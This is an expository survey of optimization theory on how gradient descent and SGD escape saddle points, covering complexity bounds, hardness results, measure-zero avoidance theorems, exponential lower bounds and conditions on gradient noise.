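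*Efficiently Escaping Saddle Points under Generalized Smoothness via Self-Bounding Regularity* (2025) relaxes the smoothness assumption to cover functions whose gradient need not be Lipschitz.

### Noisy gradients

In the standard analysis, SGD takes about ε⁻⁴ steps even to find a point where the gradient is small. To keep the noise from outweighing a gradient of size ε, the step size has to be about ε²/(ℓσ²), where σ² now bounds the mean squared length of the whole noise vector. Each step then lowers f by only about ε⁴/(ℓσ²).

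Jin and colleagues proved in 2019 that SGD with added Gaussian noise reaches an ε-second-order stationary point in about the same number of steps, if the gradient of the loss on each data point is Lipschitz. Without that assumption, their bound is d times larger.

The extra factor d comes from comparing two runs. If both runs use the same data points and the single-point gradients are Lipschitz, the gradient noise is nearly the same in both while the runs are close, so it almost cancels in their difference. Without the Lipschitz assumption, the noise can differ by about σ however close the runs are. The added noise must then be about as strong in each direction as the gradient noise is in total. Its length is therefore about σ√d and its squared length about dσ², so the step size has to shrink by a factor of d.

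Averaging the gradient over m data points per step cuts the number of steps by a factor of m without raising the total number of gradients computed, as long as m is not too large.

Several researchers had conjectured that SGD cannot do better than ε⁻⁴. Fang, Lin and Zhang (2019), in *Sharp Analysis for Nonconvex SGD Escaping from Saddle Points*, proved a bound of about ε^(−3.5). They use a larger step size, of order ε^(3/2), and a different stopping rule. Each round lasts at most about ε⁻² steps, and a new round starts if the iterate moves farther than about √ε from where the round began. If the iterate stays within that distance for the whole round, the method returns the average of that round's iterates.

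Each exit lowers f by about ε^(3/2), so there are at most about ε^(−3/2) rounds of at most ε⁻² steps, which gives ε^(−3.5) in total. The averaged point has a small gradient for three reasons:

- The iterate has moved at most √ε in ε⁻² steps of size ε^(3/2), so the stochastic gradients average to about ε.
- The average of ε⁻² independent noise vectors has length of about σε.
- The gradient at the averaged point differs from the average gradient by about ρ(√ε)² = ρε, because the Hessian is Lipschitz. A Lipschitz gradient alone would give only ℓ√ε.

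Fang and colleagues assume that the gradient noise is dispersive, so that SGD can escape saddles without added noise. A set is thin along a unit vector v if moving any of its points by σ/(4√d) or more in direction v takes the point out of the set. The noise is dispersive if, for every v and every set thin along v, the probability that the noise lands in the set is at most ¼. The region near a saddle where SGD gets stuck is thin along the escape direction, so a single step avoids it with probability at least ¾. Gaussian noise and uniform noise from a ball or sphere are dispersive, and adding an independent dispersive vector makes any noise dispersive.

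This assumption is strong, because SGD on a fixed data set never satisfies it without added noise. The gradient on a random point from the data set takes finitely many values. In two or more dimensions, some direction v is not parallel to the difference between any two of them, so the set of these values is thin along v. The noise always lands in this set, which violates the assumption.

Variance reduction improves the rate further, to about ε⁻³. These methods estimate how the gradient changes between successive points instead of estimating it from scratch each time, and they also use nested loops.

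*Negative Curvature Methods with High-Probability Complexity Guarantees for Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization* (Berahas, Bollapragada and Dong, 2026) gives a method for problems where function values, gradients and Hessians are all noisy. The method alternates gradient steps with steps along a direction of negative curvature, and compares two function values to decide which way to go along that direction. The gradient and curvature estimates only need to be accurate with a probability above one half. For a gradient tolerance ε_g and a curvature tolerance ε_H, the number of iterations is of order max(ε_g⁻², ε_H⁻³), and the probability of needing more falls exponentially. With ε_g = ε and ε_H of order √ε, the number of iterations is of order ε⁻². The noise limits how small the tolerances can be.

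The table lists the bounds for reaching an ε-second-order stationary point, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. For the 2015 method, it uses the exponent that Fang and colleagues give.

| Method | Information per step | Bound | Power of 1/ε at ε = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with added noise, Ge and colleagues, 2015 | Stochastic gradient | poly(d)·ε⁻⁸ | 10³² |
| Perturbed SGD, Jin and colleagues, 2019 | Stochastic gradient | d·ε⁻⁴ | 10¹⁶ |
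| The same, with Lipschitz single-point gradients | Stochastic gradient | ε⁻⁴ | 10¹⁶ |
| SGD with dispersive noise, Fang and colleagues, 2019 | Stochastic gradient | ε^(−3.5) | 10¹⁴ |
| Variance reduction, 2018–2019 | Stochastic gradient | ε⁻³ | 10¹² |
| Perturbed gradient descent, Jin and colleagues, 2017 | Exact gradient | ε⁻² | 10⁸ |
| Negative-curvature steps, Berahas and colleagues, 2026 | Noisy values, gradients and Hessians | ε⁻² | 10⁸ |
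| Perturbed accelerated gradient descent, 2017 | Exact gradient | ε^(−7/4) | 10⁷ |
| Hessian-vector methods, 2016 | Exact gradient, Hessian-vector product | ε^(−7/4) | 10⁷ |
| Cubic penalty, 2006 | Exact gradient, full Hessian | ε^(−3/2) | 10⁶ |

The rows count different kinds of gradient, and an exact gradient over n data points takes as much computation as n stochastic ones. At ε = 10⁻⁴, the ε⁻⁴ bound for SGD therefore amounts to less computation than the ε⁻² bound for perturbed gradient descent only when n exceeds 10⁸. The ε^(−3.5) bound does so only when n exceeds 10⁶.

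### When the accuracy is part of the input

All these bounds grow like a power of 1/ε. Complexity theory measures running time against the length of the input, so a running time polynomial in 1/ε is exponential in the input length when ε is given in binary. An efficient method would have to be polynomial in log(1/ε). For example, ε = 10⁻²⁷ takes about 90 bits to write, but the bound for perturbed gradient descent is then more than 10⁵⁴ steps.

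Two classes of search problems describe how hard this is. PLS (polynomial local search) contains the problems that reduce to finding, among 2ⁿ points that each have an easily computed value and neighbour, a point whose neighbour has no lower value. CLS (continuous local search) contains the problems that reduce to the continuous version, where the points form a bounded region and each point's value and neighbour vary continuously. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it.

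CLS is part of PLS, and researchers widely believe it is smaller. *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (2020) proved that CLS consists of the problems in both PLS and PPAD, a class whose complete problems include finding approximate fixed points of continuous maps. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PLS-complete or CLS-complete problem.

Hollender and Zampetakis proved in *The Computational Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Non-Convex Optimization* (2023) that finding a point with a small gradient is PLS-complete when there are no constraints. Kontogiannis, Pollatos and colleagues proved the same for ε-second-order stationary points in *The Computational Complexity of Finding Second-Order Stationary Points* (2024), so in this sense avoiding strict saddles makes the problem no harder. Their proof needed a different local search, because a search along the axes can stop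 at a strict saddle. On x²y − xy, for example, the origin and its four neighbours on a unit grid all have the same value, so the search stops at the origin, although the Hessian there has an eigenvalue of −1. They added steps along directions of negative curvature.

On a bounded region with flat sides, it is only CLS-complete to find a nearly stationary point, meaning one where a gradient step, projected back into the region, barely moves. *The Computational Complexity of Avoiding Strict Saddle Points in Constrained Optimization* (Kontogiannis, Panageas and Pollatos, 2026) shows that adding the curvature condition makes the problem PLS-hard. Even on the unit square, for functions with ℓ = ρ = 1, it is PLS-hard to find a point with gradient norm at most ε and no Hessian eigenvalue below −√ε. The problem stays hard when every nearly stationary point is at least 1/12 away from the boundary,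 so the edges of the square do not cause the difficulty. In one dimension the problem is easy.

Their proof starts from a PLS-complete problem about a circuit C that maps each number from 1 to 2ⁿ to a number in the same range, with C(1) > 1. The task is to find a v such that either C(v) < v, or C(v) > v and C maps C(v) to itself. For each v that C does not map to itself, the proof builds a column in a landscape over a large square, with a downhill corridor from that column to the column of C(v). Descent follows the corridors, and only the columns of solutions end in acceptable points.

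The function must also slope down from the edges of the square towards the interior, and joining these regions creates extra stationary points, each with clear negative curvature. Some of these saddles are unavoidable unless PLS = CLS. Without them, finding a nearly stationary point on the square, a problem in CLS, would solve the circuit problem.

The large square is more than 6 · 2ⁿ wide. After shrinking it to the unit square and rescaling f so that ℓ = ρ = 1, the required ε is of order 2^(−4n) or smaller, which for n = 20 means about 10⁻²⁷. The number of bits needed to write ε grows only in proportion to n, so the result is consistent with algorithms that take 1/ε² steps. It is also consistent with the logarithmic bounds for strict-saddle functions, which treat τ, γ and the other constants as fixed, whereas here the gradient threshold falls like 2^(−3n) and the curvature threshold like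 2^(−2n) in the shrunken landscape.

Kontogiannis and colleagues conclude that, unless PLS = CLS, no efficient, deterministic, continuous update rule x ↦ A(x) can guarantee that every point it moves by less than a fixed multiple of ε is an acceptable answer. With such a rule, finding an approximate fixed point of A would be enough to find an acceptable answer, which would put the problem in PPAD. Since the problem is PLS-hard, all of PLS would then lie in PPAD, and so in CLS.

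The function (x² − 1)², which has minima at −1 and 1 and a maximum at 0, shows the obstacle. A rule that never steps uphill must move left from points just left of 0 and right from points just right of it. If the rule is continuous, it cannot move at 0 itself, where the second derivative is −4. The rule x ↦ (x + 1)/2 does move at 0, because it always moves toward the minimum at 1, but it moves uphill from −1 and requires knowing in advance where a minimum is.

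In two dimensions, a continuous rule also cannot always choose a direction of lowest curvature. For x³/6 − xy²/2, the eigenvector for the Hessian's negative eigenvalue makes only half a turn as the point goes once around the unit circle, so it ends up pointing the opposite way.

Plain gradient descent with a fixed step size is a continuous update rule, and it stops at saddle points. The theorem does not apply to perturbed gradient descent, both because its jumps are random and because the gradient threshold that triggers them makes the rule discontinuous.

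## Gradient descent without noise

Perturbed gradient descent leaves saddles because it adds random jumps. Plain gradient descent has no such jumps, and on x² − y² it converges to the saddle from every start on the x-axis. But a randomly drawn start misses the x-axis with probability one, because the axis is only a line in the plane. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues proved in *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) that, for strict saddles in general, gradient descent from a random start avoids converging to the saddle with probability one.

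### The theorem

Let f have continuous second derivatives and an ℓ-Lipschitz gradient, and let the step size η be below 1/ℓ. Then the starting points from which gradient descent converges to a strict saddle form a set of measure zero. A starting point drawn from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, lies in this set with probability zero. So if gradient descent converges, the Hessian at the limit almost surely has no negative eigenvalue. If every critical point of f is a local minimum or a strict saddle, the limit is almost surely a local minimum.

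The first version assumed that the saddles are isolated. Panageas and Piliouras (2016), in a paper with the same main title, removed this assumption and required the Lipschitz condition only on a convex region that gradient descent never leaves. This helps with functions such as x²/2 + (y² − 1)²/4, whose gradient is not Lipschitz on the whole plane. On the strip |y| ≤ 1.5, ℓ is 5.75 and a step with η = 0.1 from any point of the strip ends inside it, so the theorem applies there.

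### Why the trapped starts have measure zero

Gradient descent applies the map g(x) = x − η∇f(x) over and over. The joint paper of the two groups, *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points*, gives the argument in this form:

1. The gradient is zero at a strict saddle x*, so g(x*) = x*. The saddle is a fixed point of the map.
2. The derivative of g is the matrix I − η∇²f(x), so each Hessian eigenvalue λ gives an eigenvalue 1 − ηλ. At a strict saddle some λ is negative, and g stretches small displacements in that direction by a factor above 1.
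3. By the centre-stable manifold theorem, a standard result on dynamical systems, there are a neighbourhood B of x* and a smooth surface W through x* such that every run that stays in B forever lies on W. The dimension of W is the number of eigenvalues of the derivative with absolute value at most 1. This is at most d − 1, so W has measure zero.
4. A run that converges to x* enters B at some step m and never leaves again. Its m-th point therefore lies on W, and its start is one of the points that m applications of g carry into W.
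5. Since η < 1/ℓ, every eigenvalue 1 − ηλ is positive, so the derivative of g is invertible everywhere. Near each point g then has a smooth inverse, and a smooth map cannot turn a set of measure zero into one of positive measure. The points that g carries into W therefore have measure zero, and so do the points that g carries into those, and so on back to the start.
6. The step m can be any whole number, but countably many sets of measure zero together still have measure zero.

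For x² − y², the eigenvalues in the second step are 1 − 2η and 1 + 2η, and W is the x-axis. With η < ½, no point off the axis lands on it, so gradient descent converges to the saddle exactly when it starts on the axis.

The fifth step matters when the update map is nonlinear. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* also treats x²/2 + (y² − 1)²/4, up to a constant, and gives the x-axis as the full set of trapped starts. With η = 0.1 there are others, far outside the strip. The update for y is 1.1y − 0.1y³, which is zero at y = ±√11, so a run that starts on either line lands on the x-axis in one step. Runs that start at y ≈ ±4.32 reach one of these lines in one step and the axis in two. Infinitely many such lines approach y = ±√21, but their total area is zero.

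The proof needs one more idea when the saddles are not isolated. If f(x, y, z) = x² − y², every point of the z-axis is a strict saddle, and the starting points that converge to each saddle form a line. There are uncountably many of these lines, and a union of uncountably many sets of measure zero can be the whole space. Panageas and Piliouras used the fact that the manifold theorem covers every run that stays in B, including runs that converge to a different saddle in B. Countably many such neighbourhoods cover all the strict saddles, so the sixth step still works. In this example, the starting points that converge to saddles form the plane y = 0.

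### Larger steps

The condition η < 1/ℓ ensures that the derivative of g is invertible. In *Extending the Step-Size Restriction for Gradient Descent to Avoid Strict Saddle Points*, Schaeffer and McCalla (2020) give an example where gradient descent with a step size of exactly 1/ℓ converges to a strict saddle from a whole region of starting points. Their function is y²/4 − q(y)x², where q is 1 for y ≤ 10, −1 for y ≥ 30 and smooth in between. It has a strict saddle at the origin, and ℓ is 2 on a suitable region around it. For y ≥ 30 the function is x² + y²/4, so a step of size ½ from there sets x to exactly zero. After that x stays at zero and y shrinks by a quarter at each step, so the run converges to the saddle.

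Schaeffer and McCalla proved that gradient descent with a step size η up to 2/ℓ avoids strict saddles if the points where 1/η is an eigenvalue of the Hessian have measure zero and include no saddle. Musat and Boumal (2026), in *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too*, removed both the upper limit and the Lipschitz condition. They proved that gradient descent avoids strict saddles for almost every step size on any function with continuous second derivatives.

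Their proof fixes x and treats the determinant of I − η∇²f(x) as a polynomial in η. This polynomial has degree at most d and equals 1 at η = 0, so it is zero for at most d values of η. Since each x has only finitely many such η, the set of pairs (x, η) for which the determinant is zero has measure zero. Therefore, for almost every η, the set of x where the determinant is zero also has measure zero. This is enough for the fifth step, which allows the map to be non-invertible on a set of measure zero. The proof also uses a more general version of the manifold theorem that does not require invertibility at the saddle.

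"Almost every" is necessary here. Musat and Boumal construct a smooth function that equals (x² − y²)/2 within distance 1 of the origin and (x² + y²)/2 beyond distance 2. With η = 1, gradient descent started anywhere beyond distance 2 reaches the saddle at the origin in one step. With η = 0.99, the first step ends at one per cent of the starting distance from the origin, and the run can then move away from the saddle.

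A fixed step size above 2/ℓ may prevent convergence altogether, however. Avoidance only means that the run does not converge to a strict saddle.

### Line search

In practice, people often choose the step size by backtracking. They start with a large step size η̄ and multiply it by a fixed factor, such as ½, until the step decreases f by at least rη‖∇f(x)‖², where η is the current step size and r is a fixed fraction.

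This is harder to analyse than a fixed step because the step size now depends on the position. Neighbouring points can get different steps, which makes the update map discontinuous, and the manifold theorem needs a smooth map. Treating each possible step size as a separate smooth map does not fix this, because the theorem applies to a single map used repeatedly. The order in which the method uses the separate maps depends on the starting point, and near a saddle it might keep switching between them forever.

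Musat and Boumal modify the line search so that, when the gradient norm is below a chosen threshold, it starts from the last accepted step size instead of η̄, which they call a stabilised line search. If a run converges to a saddle, the gradient norm eventually stays below the threshold, and from then on the step size cannot increase. It also cannot shrink indefinitely, because the gradient is Lipschitz near the saddle, so every small enough step passes the test. Only finitely many step sizes remain possible, so the step size eventually becomes constant.

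From then on, the method is gradient descent with a fixed step size, and the first three steps of the argument apply. Tracing the iterates back to the start depends on which map the method used at each earlier iteration. There are only countably many candidate maps, and for almost every η̄ they all have the property needed in the fifth step of the argument. The trapped starting points therefore have measure zero for almost every η̄.

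The function with the two discs again rules out a result that holds for every η̄, because with η̄ = 1 and r ≤ ½ the line search accepts the step that lands on the saddle. The question is still open for the unmodified backtracking rule.

### Other first-order methods

*First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* applies the same argument to several other methods. For each method, the update map must be invertible and its derivative at a strict saddle must have an eigenvalue of absolute value above 1.

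The proximal point method moves from x to the z that minimises f(z) + ‖z − x‖²/(2η). The derivative of this map is the inverse of I + η∇²f, so a Hessian eigenvalue of −γ gives the derivative an eigenvalue of 1/(1 − ηγ), which is above 1 when η < 1/ℓ.

Coordinate descent updates one variable at a time, in a fixed order. The derivative of one full pass is a product of d matrices and is usually not symmetric, so its eigenvalues are hard to find. The proof therefore tracks yᵀHy, where H is the Hessian at the saddle and y is a small displacement that starts along a direction of negative curvature. Each pass multiplies this negative quantity by at least a fixed factor above 1. Since yᵀHy is never below −ℓ‖y‖², the displacement must grow exponentially. The step size only has to be below 1/ℓ_max, where ℓ_max is the largest curvature along any coordinate axis. If every entry of the Hessian is 1, then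 ℓ = d but ℓ_max = 1, so coordinate descent can use a step size d times as large as gradient descent can.

The paper also covers block coordinate descent, gradient descent on closed, bounded surfaces, and mirror descent, which measures distance in a way suited to the constraints. One example of mirror descent is the multiplicative weights method, which multiplies each probability by a factor and then rescales them all to sum to 1. The theorem covers only saddles where all the probabilities are positive, so it excludes the corners, where one probability is 1 and the rest are 0. Every corner is a fixed point of the method for any f.

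Randomised coordinate descent picks the variable to update at random. Each update is proportional to a partial derivative, and all partial derivatives are zero at a saddle, so this randomness does not move the method off a saddle as added noise does. Chen, Li and Li (2025) proved in *Randomized Coordinate Gradient Descent Almost Surely Escapes Strict Saddle Points* that, for almost every combination of a starting point and a sequence of random choices, the method does not converge to a strict saddle. They assume that the step size is below 1/ℓ, and that the Hessian has no zero eigenvalue at any strict saddle and is Lipschitz near each one.

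On x² − y², each step multiplies x by 1 − 2η or y by 1 + 2η, with equal probability, so ln |y| grows by ½ ln(1 + 2η) per step on average. In general, the steps near a saddle act like a product of random matrices, and Chen and colleagues use the fact that the largest average growth rate of this product is positive. The surface W now depends on the random choices, but it still has at most d − 1 dimensions. The random version of the manifold theorem covers only runs that stay within a random and possibly shrinking distance of the saddle, so they also had to prove that almost every run that converges to a saddle does so exponentially fast. An earlier analysis also needed random step sizes and a technical condition that excluded Hessians made of a positive and a negative block, such as that of x² − y².

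### A non-strict saddle can trap an interval

The theorem does not extend to non-strict saddles. On f(x) = x³, gradient descent repeats

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ(1 − 3ηxₜ).

With η = 0.1, gradient descent started anywhere between 0 and 10/3 stays positive and decreases to 0. Zero is not a local minimum, but a random start between −5 and 5 converges to it with probability 1/3. The step size is not the cause, because ℓ = 6 on [−1, 1] and 0.1 is below 1/6.

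For x³, the argument fails at its second step because the second derivative is zero at the origin. The derivative of the update map there is therefore 1, and no direction stretches. The centre-stable surface has the same dimension as the line, so the argument doesn't show that it has measure zero. Convergence is also slow. From x = 1, gradient descent is still at about 0.0033 after 1,000 steps. Musat and Boumal use the same function to show that their line-search theorem cannot cover non-strict saddles either.

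### One saddle takes little time

The theorem does not limit the time that a run spends near a saddle before leaving. Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, studied this question, beginning with x₁² − x₂². For η = ¼, the update is

x₁ → x₁/2 and x₂ → 3x₂/2.

Gradient descent started within 1.5⁻ᴺ of the x₁-axis needs at least N steps before |x₂| passes 1. For N = 1,000, that distance is about 10⁻¹⁷⁶, and no one would deliberately start that close.

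For a random start, this delay is usually short. If the start is uniform on the square where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1, the probability that the run is still in the square after t steps is 1.5⁻ᵗ. It takes three steps to leave on average, and the probability that it needs more than 35 is below one in a million.

This calculation relies on x₂ being spread evenly when the run reaches the saddle. Du and colleagues also describe a function with a long slope leading to the saddle, where each step along the slope moves x₁ by 1 and halves x₂. After R steps on the slope, x₂ is 2ᴿ times smaller, and the run needs about 1.7R more steps to leave the saddle. The delay here is only proportional to R, but a saddle can have the same effect as the slope, because it shrinks some coordinates while the run leaves along another.

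### A chain of saddles

Suppose gradient descent passes two saddles in succession. At the first, the function has curvature −γ along x₁ and h > 0 along x₂. At the second, it has curvature −γ along x₂. If the run spends t₁ steps at the first saddle, each step multiplies x₂ by 1 − ηh ≤ e^(−ηh). At the second saddle, x₂ grows by a factor of at most e^(ηγ) per step, so it needs at least (h/γ)t₁ steps to make up for the shrinkage. The total time is therefore at least (1 + h/γ)t₁.

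The same argument extends to d coordinates and d saddles. While the run is at one saddle, the coordinates that lead down from all the later saddles keep shrinking, so each saddle multiplies the total time by at least 1 + h/γ.

The table shows the effect for η = ¼ and curvatures of 2 and −2. All coordinates start at 0.5, and the run leaves a saddle when the coordinate that leads down from it reaches 1. The calculation ignores the zones between saddles.

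| Saddle | Steps spent there | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 6 | 8 |
| 3rd | 16 | 24 |
| 5th | 117 | 184 |
| 10th | 17,084 | 27,076 |

Gradient descent takes about 580 million steps in total to pass twenty saddles. If a random jump moved the relevant coordinate back to 0.01 at each saddle, each escape would take 12 steps after the jump, or 240 steps for all twenty.

Du and colleagues turn this idea into a smooth function on the whole space. They join quadratic pieces with polynomial transition zones into a bent tube that leads from the origin past d saddles to a minimum. Mirroring the tube along every coordinate axis gives 2^d minima, at the points whose coordinates are all ±c for a constant c. The saddles have ±c in their first few coordinates and 0 in the rest. They use a classical extension theorem to define the function outside the tubes. The extension may create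 new stationary points, but gradient descent never leaves the tubes.

The constructed function has d variables, and the bounds on its values and derivatives grow at most polynomially with d. If gradient descent starts at a point drawn uniformly from the cube [−1, 1]ᵈ and uses a step size η ≤ 1/ℓ, then with probability one it stays at least a constant distance from every local minimum for a number of steps exponential in d. In this construction 1 + h/γ is about 3.72, which gives a lower limit of about 136,000 steps for d = 10 and 10²⁸ steps for d = 50. On the same function, perturbed gradient descent gets within ε of a minimum in a number of steps polynomial in d and 1/ε, with probability at least 1 − e⁻ᵈ.

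In this example, the strict-saddle constants inside the tubes do not depend on d. Every point near a saddle has a curvature of −2 in some direction, the gradient norm in the transition zones is above 5, and all curvatures around the minima are about 5.4. All the minima have the same value. The strict-saddle conditions alone therefore do not guarantee plain gradient descent the polynomial bounds that hold for the perturbed version.

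By rescaling the function, Du and colleagues extend the result from a uniformly random starting point to any starting distribution that puts most of its probability in some cube, including Gaussians. However, the minima in their construction lie outside the region where the run starts, and Du and colleagues leave open whether gradient descent can be this slow when a minimum lies inside that region.

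### Simulations and a two-dimensional example

Du and colleagues ran gradient descent and its perturbed version on their function with d = 5 and d = 10, several values of the upward curvature h, and a step size of 1/(2h). The perturbed version made jumps of length at most 0.027 when the gradient norm was at most about 0.027, and waited only one step between jumps. It converged faster in every run. Plots of f against the number of steps have a flat stretch for each saddle. For gradient descent, each stretch was longer than the last by a roughly constant factor, which increased with h, while for the perturbed version the stretches all had about the same length.

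Gradient descent can take exponential time even in two dimensions. In *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time*, Zuo (2020) arranges n saddles like a staircase in the plane. Gradient descent leaves the first saddle to the right, the second upwards, the third to the right again, and so on. While one coordinate moves away from a saddle, the other approaches the line from which it must later escape. Reaching the minimum takes at least a constant times (h/γ)ⁿ steps. The function does not have continuous second derivatives, so the theorem does not cover it, and Zuo leaves open whether a smoother version exists.

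Zuo's simulation used nine saddles. Gradient descent slowed at each saddle, as predicted, and then stopped because of rounding. The coordinate had come so close to the line that the computer stored it as exactly on the line, where the gradient has no component pointing off it. When Zuo added Gaussian noise of variance 0.1 to each coordinate at every step, gradient descent reached the minimum quickly.

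The same thing would happen in the table's example. Double-precision arithmetic cannot represent positive numbers below about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, so the eighth coordinate would round to zero after 1,074 steps, while the run is still at the seventh saddle. Once the run reached the eighth saddle, it would stay there forever. Rounding therefore raises the probability of choosing a starting point that gets stuck at a saddle from zero to one.

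### What "almost surely" covers

"Almost surely" refers to the random draw of the starting point, so the guarantee does not apply when the start follows a fixed rule. For example, setting all variables to zero, a natural choice, starts gradient descent at the saddle point of x²/2 + (y² − 1)²/4.

The theorem also does not guarantee convergence. On x² − y², almost every run goes off to infinity. Musat and Boumal add a condition that rules out runs that stay in a bounded region without converging. It holds for every real-analytic function (one that equals its Taylor series near each point), including all polynomials. Under this condition, every run of their line-search method either leaves every bounded region or converges to a single point. For almost every η̄ and almost every start, any such limit has no negative Hessian eigenvalue, though it can still be a spurious minimum or a non-strict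 saddle.

The exponential lower bound is a worst case, and the structure of some problems prevents such slow convergence. Du and colleagues cite work showing that gradient descent for computing the square root of a matrix, from a reasonable random start, stays away from all the saddles and converges quickly. They expect SGD from a random start to take exponential time in the worst case too, unless its noise has a component in every direction.

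## When SGD's own noise is enough

The only noise in SGD as people usually run it is the sampling noise eₜ = gₜ − ∇f(xₜ), whereas the method of Ge and colleagues also adds artificial noise. Whether sampling noise helps SGD escape a saddle depends on the model and the data.

### What it takes to get stuck

In the quadratic model of a strict saddle, the displacement y along the escape direction follows the same recursion as before, except that the step size ηₜ may now change and the noise ξₜ comes only from sampling:

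yₜ₊₁ = (1 + ηₜγ)yₜ − ηₜξₜ.

Write Pₜ for the product of the first t growth factors, (1 + η₀γ)(1 + η₁γ)…(1 + ηₜ₋₁γ). Dividing each update by Pₜ₊₁ and adding up the results gives

yₜ = Pₜ · (y₀ − Σ ηₛξₛ/Pₛ₊₁),

with s running from 0 to t − 1. If the step sizes add up to infinity, Pₜ grows without limit, so the run can converge to the saddle only if the bracket shrinks to zero. That requires

y₀ = Σ ηₛξₛ/Pₛ₊₁,

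now summed over all s. The starting displacement has to equal a weighted sum of all the noise still to come.

Randomness in either the noise or the starting point makes this very unlikely. If ξₛ is an independent coin flip between −1 and 1 at every step, the sum depends on infinitely many flips and equals any particular number with probability zero, so SGD escapes from any given start with probability one. If all the noise is instead fixed in advance, the sum is a single number, and a random y₀ with a density equals it with probability zero. This second argument also covers gradient descent, where the noise is zero. Theorems about SGD without added noise rely on one of these two arguments.

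### Noise in every direction

The usual assumption about the noise is unit excitation. It requires a constant b > 0 such that

E[max{0, ⟨eₜ, v⟩} | x₀, …, xₜ] ≥ b

for every unit vector v and every step t. Since eₜ has mean zero, the left side is half the average of |⟨eₜ, v⟩|. The noise must therefore have an average size of at least 2b along every direction, wherever the run goes. The random unit vectors that Ge and colleagues add satisfy this on their own, with b = 1/π ≈ 0.32 in two dimensions and b ≈ 0.0004 in a million.

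The classical result comes from Pemantle's 1990 paper *Nonconvergence to Unstable Points in Urn Models and Stochastic Approximations*, which predates the term "strict saddle". Pemantle proved that a particle whose t-th step has size of order 1/t and points on average along a fixed vector field cannot converge to certain zeros of the field if the noise is "sufficiently omnidirectional". For SGD the field is −∇f, and these zeros include saddles whose Hessian is invertible. The result does not cover saddles with a flat direction, which include all saddles that belong to a continuous family.

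Mertikopoulos, Hallak and colleagues (2020), in *On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems*, removed the restriction to invertible Hessians. Their theorem assumes the following:

- The function f is ℓ-smooth and its gradient is bounded. For every level below its supremum, the points where f is at or below that level form a bounded set, and so do the points where the gradient norm is below some positive threshold.
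- The noise has mean zero, never exceeds a fixed size, and satisfies unit excitation.
- The step size is proportional to 1/tᵖ for some p between 0 and 1, with p = 1 allowed.

Under these conditions, from any starting point, SGD has probability zero of converging to a strict saddle manifold. Such a manifold is a smooth connected set of strict saddles along which the Hessian's non-zero eigenvalues stay a fixed distance from zero. The proof combines Pemantle's estimate, which shows that certain random processes avoid zero, with the geometry of gradient flow around the manifold.

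The theorem is only meaningful with a shrinking step size. Mertikopoulos and colleagues point out that SGD with a constant step size and persistent noise does not converge to anything, so proving that it does not converge to a saddle would be trivial. They also show that, with shrinking steps, a run that stays near a minimum with a positive definite Hessian has a mean squared distance from it of order 1/tᵖ. The theorem does not give the time a run takes to leave a saddle.

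### Noise in the direction that matters

At any one point, escape needs noise only along a direction of negative curvature. *Escaping Saddles with Stochastic Gradients* builds its assumption on this. Let v be an eigenvector for the smallest Hessian eigenvalue at x, and let g be the stochastic gradient at x. The "correlated negative curvature" condition requires a constant c > 0 such that

E[⟨v, g⟩²] ≥ c

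at every x. Two theorems use it, and both also assume that the gradients on single data points are bounded. One covers gradient descent that takes an occasional SGD step in place of a random jump. It finds a point with gradient norm at most ε and no eigenvalue below −√ρ·ε^(2/5) in about 1/(cε)² steps. The other covers SGD that uses a larger step size at regular intervals, and its bound grows like c⁻⁴ε⁻¹⁰, for the stricter curvature tolerance √ρ·ε.

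The dimension d does not appear in these bounds, but c can depend on it. Noise of fixed length spread evenly over d dimensions has c = 1/d, so 1/c² = d². The bounds are independent of d only if c does not shrink as the model grows.

For one class of models there is a proof. In learning a half-space, the loss on a data point z is φ(wᵀz), where w holds the parameters and z has length at most 1. Suppose |φ″| ≤ k|φ′|, which holds for the sigmoid and softplus functions with k = 1. If v is a unit eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue λ < 0, then

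|λ| = |E[φ″(wᵀz)(zᵀv)²]| ≤ k·E|φ′(wᵀz)(zᵀv)| ≤ k·√E[⟨v, g⟩²].

The middle step uses |zᵀv| ≤ 1. So E[⟨v, g⟩²] is at least (λ/k)² in any dimension, and the noise at a saddle is stronger where the downward curvature is stronger.

This is slightly weaker than the theorems require, because (λ/k)² is not a fixed constant. At the curvature tolerance √ρ·ε^(2/5), it is only of order ε^(4/5), and substituting that for c changes the ε⁻² bound to ε^(−3.6).

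For neural networks the evidence is empirical. Daneshmand and colleagues took networks that classify MNIST handwritten digits and drew 30 random settings of the weights for each. At each setting they normalised the gradients of single examples, projected them onto the eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue, and averaged the squares. They did the same with isotropic random vectors. As the networks grew wider or deeper, the average for the random vectors fell like 1/d, while the average for the gradients stayed roughly level. The average for the gradients was also larger for eigenvectors with more negative eigenvalues.

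This supports the assumption but does not test it at saddles, where it matters most, because the networks had random weights. Away from a stationary point, the average of ⟨v, g⟩² also includes the square of the full gradient's component along v, which is not noise and is zero at a saddle.

The dispersive noise of Fang and colleagues, which gives SGD a faster rate, is a stronger condition than unit excitation. The points whose component along v is less than σ/(8√d) in absolute value form a slab that is thin along v, so dispersive noise lands in it with probability at most ¼. The average of |⟨eₜ, v⟩| is therefore at least ¾ · σ/(8√d), and unit excitation holds with b = 3σ/(64√d). The converse is false, because sampling from a fixed data set can satisfy unit excitation if there are enough data points, but it never gives dispersive noise in two or more dimensions. Fang and colleagues have in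 mind an endless stream of fresh data, or methods that estimate gradients from function values at Gaussian points.

### Where the sampling noise runs out

If f is the average of n losses f₁, …, fₙ, the sampling noise at x takes one of the n values ∇fᵢ(x) − ∇f(x). These vectors sum to zero, so they span at most n − 1 dimensions, and averaging over a batch keeps the noise in that span. If the dimension d is at least n, some direction gets no noise and unit excitation fails. *Stochastic Saddle Avoidance Beyond Unit Excitation and Smoothness* gives the example of ImageNet, which has about a million training images, while standard image models have more than ten million parameters. Mertikopoulos and colleagues write that their assumption holds for generic sums with at least d terms, but by this count at least d + 1 are needed.

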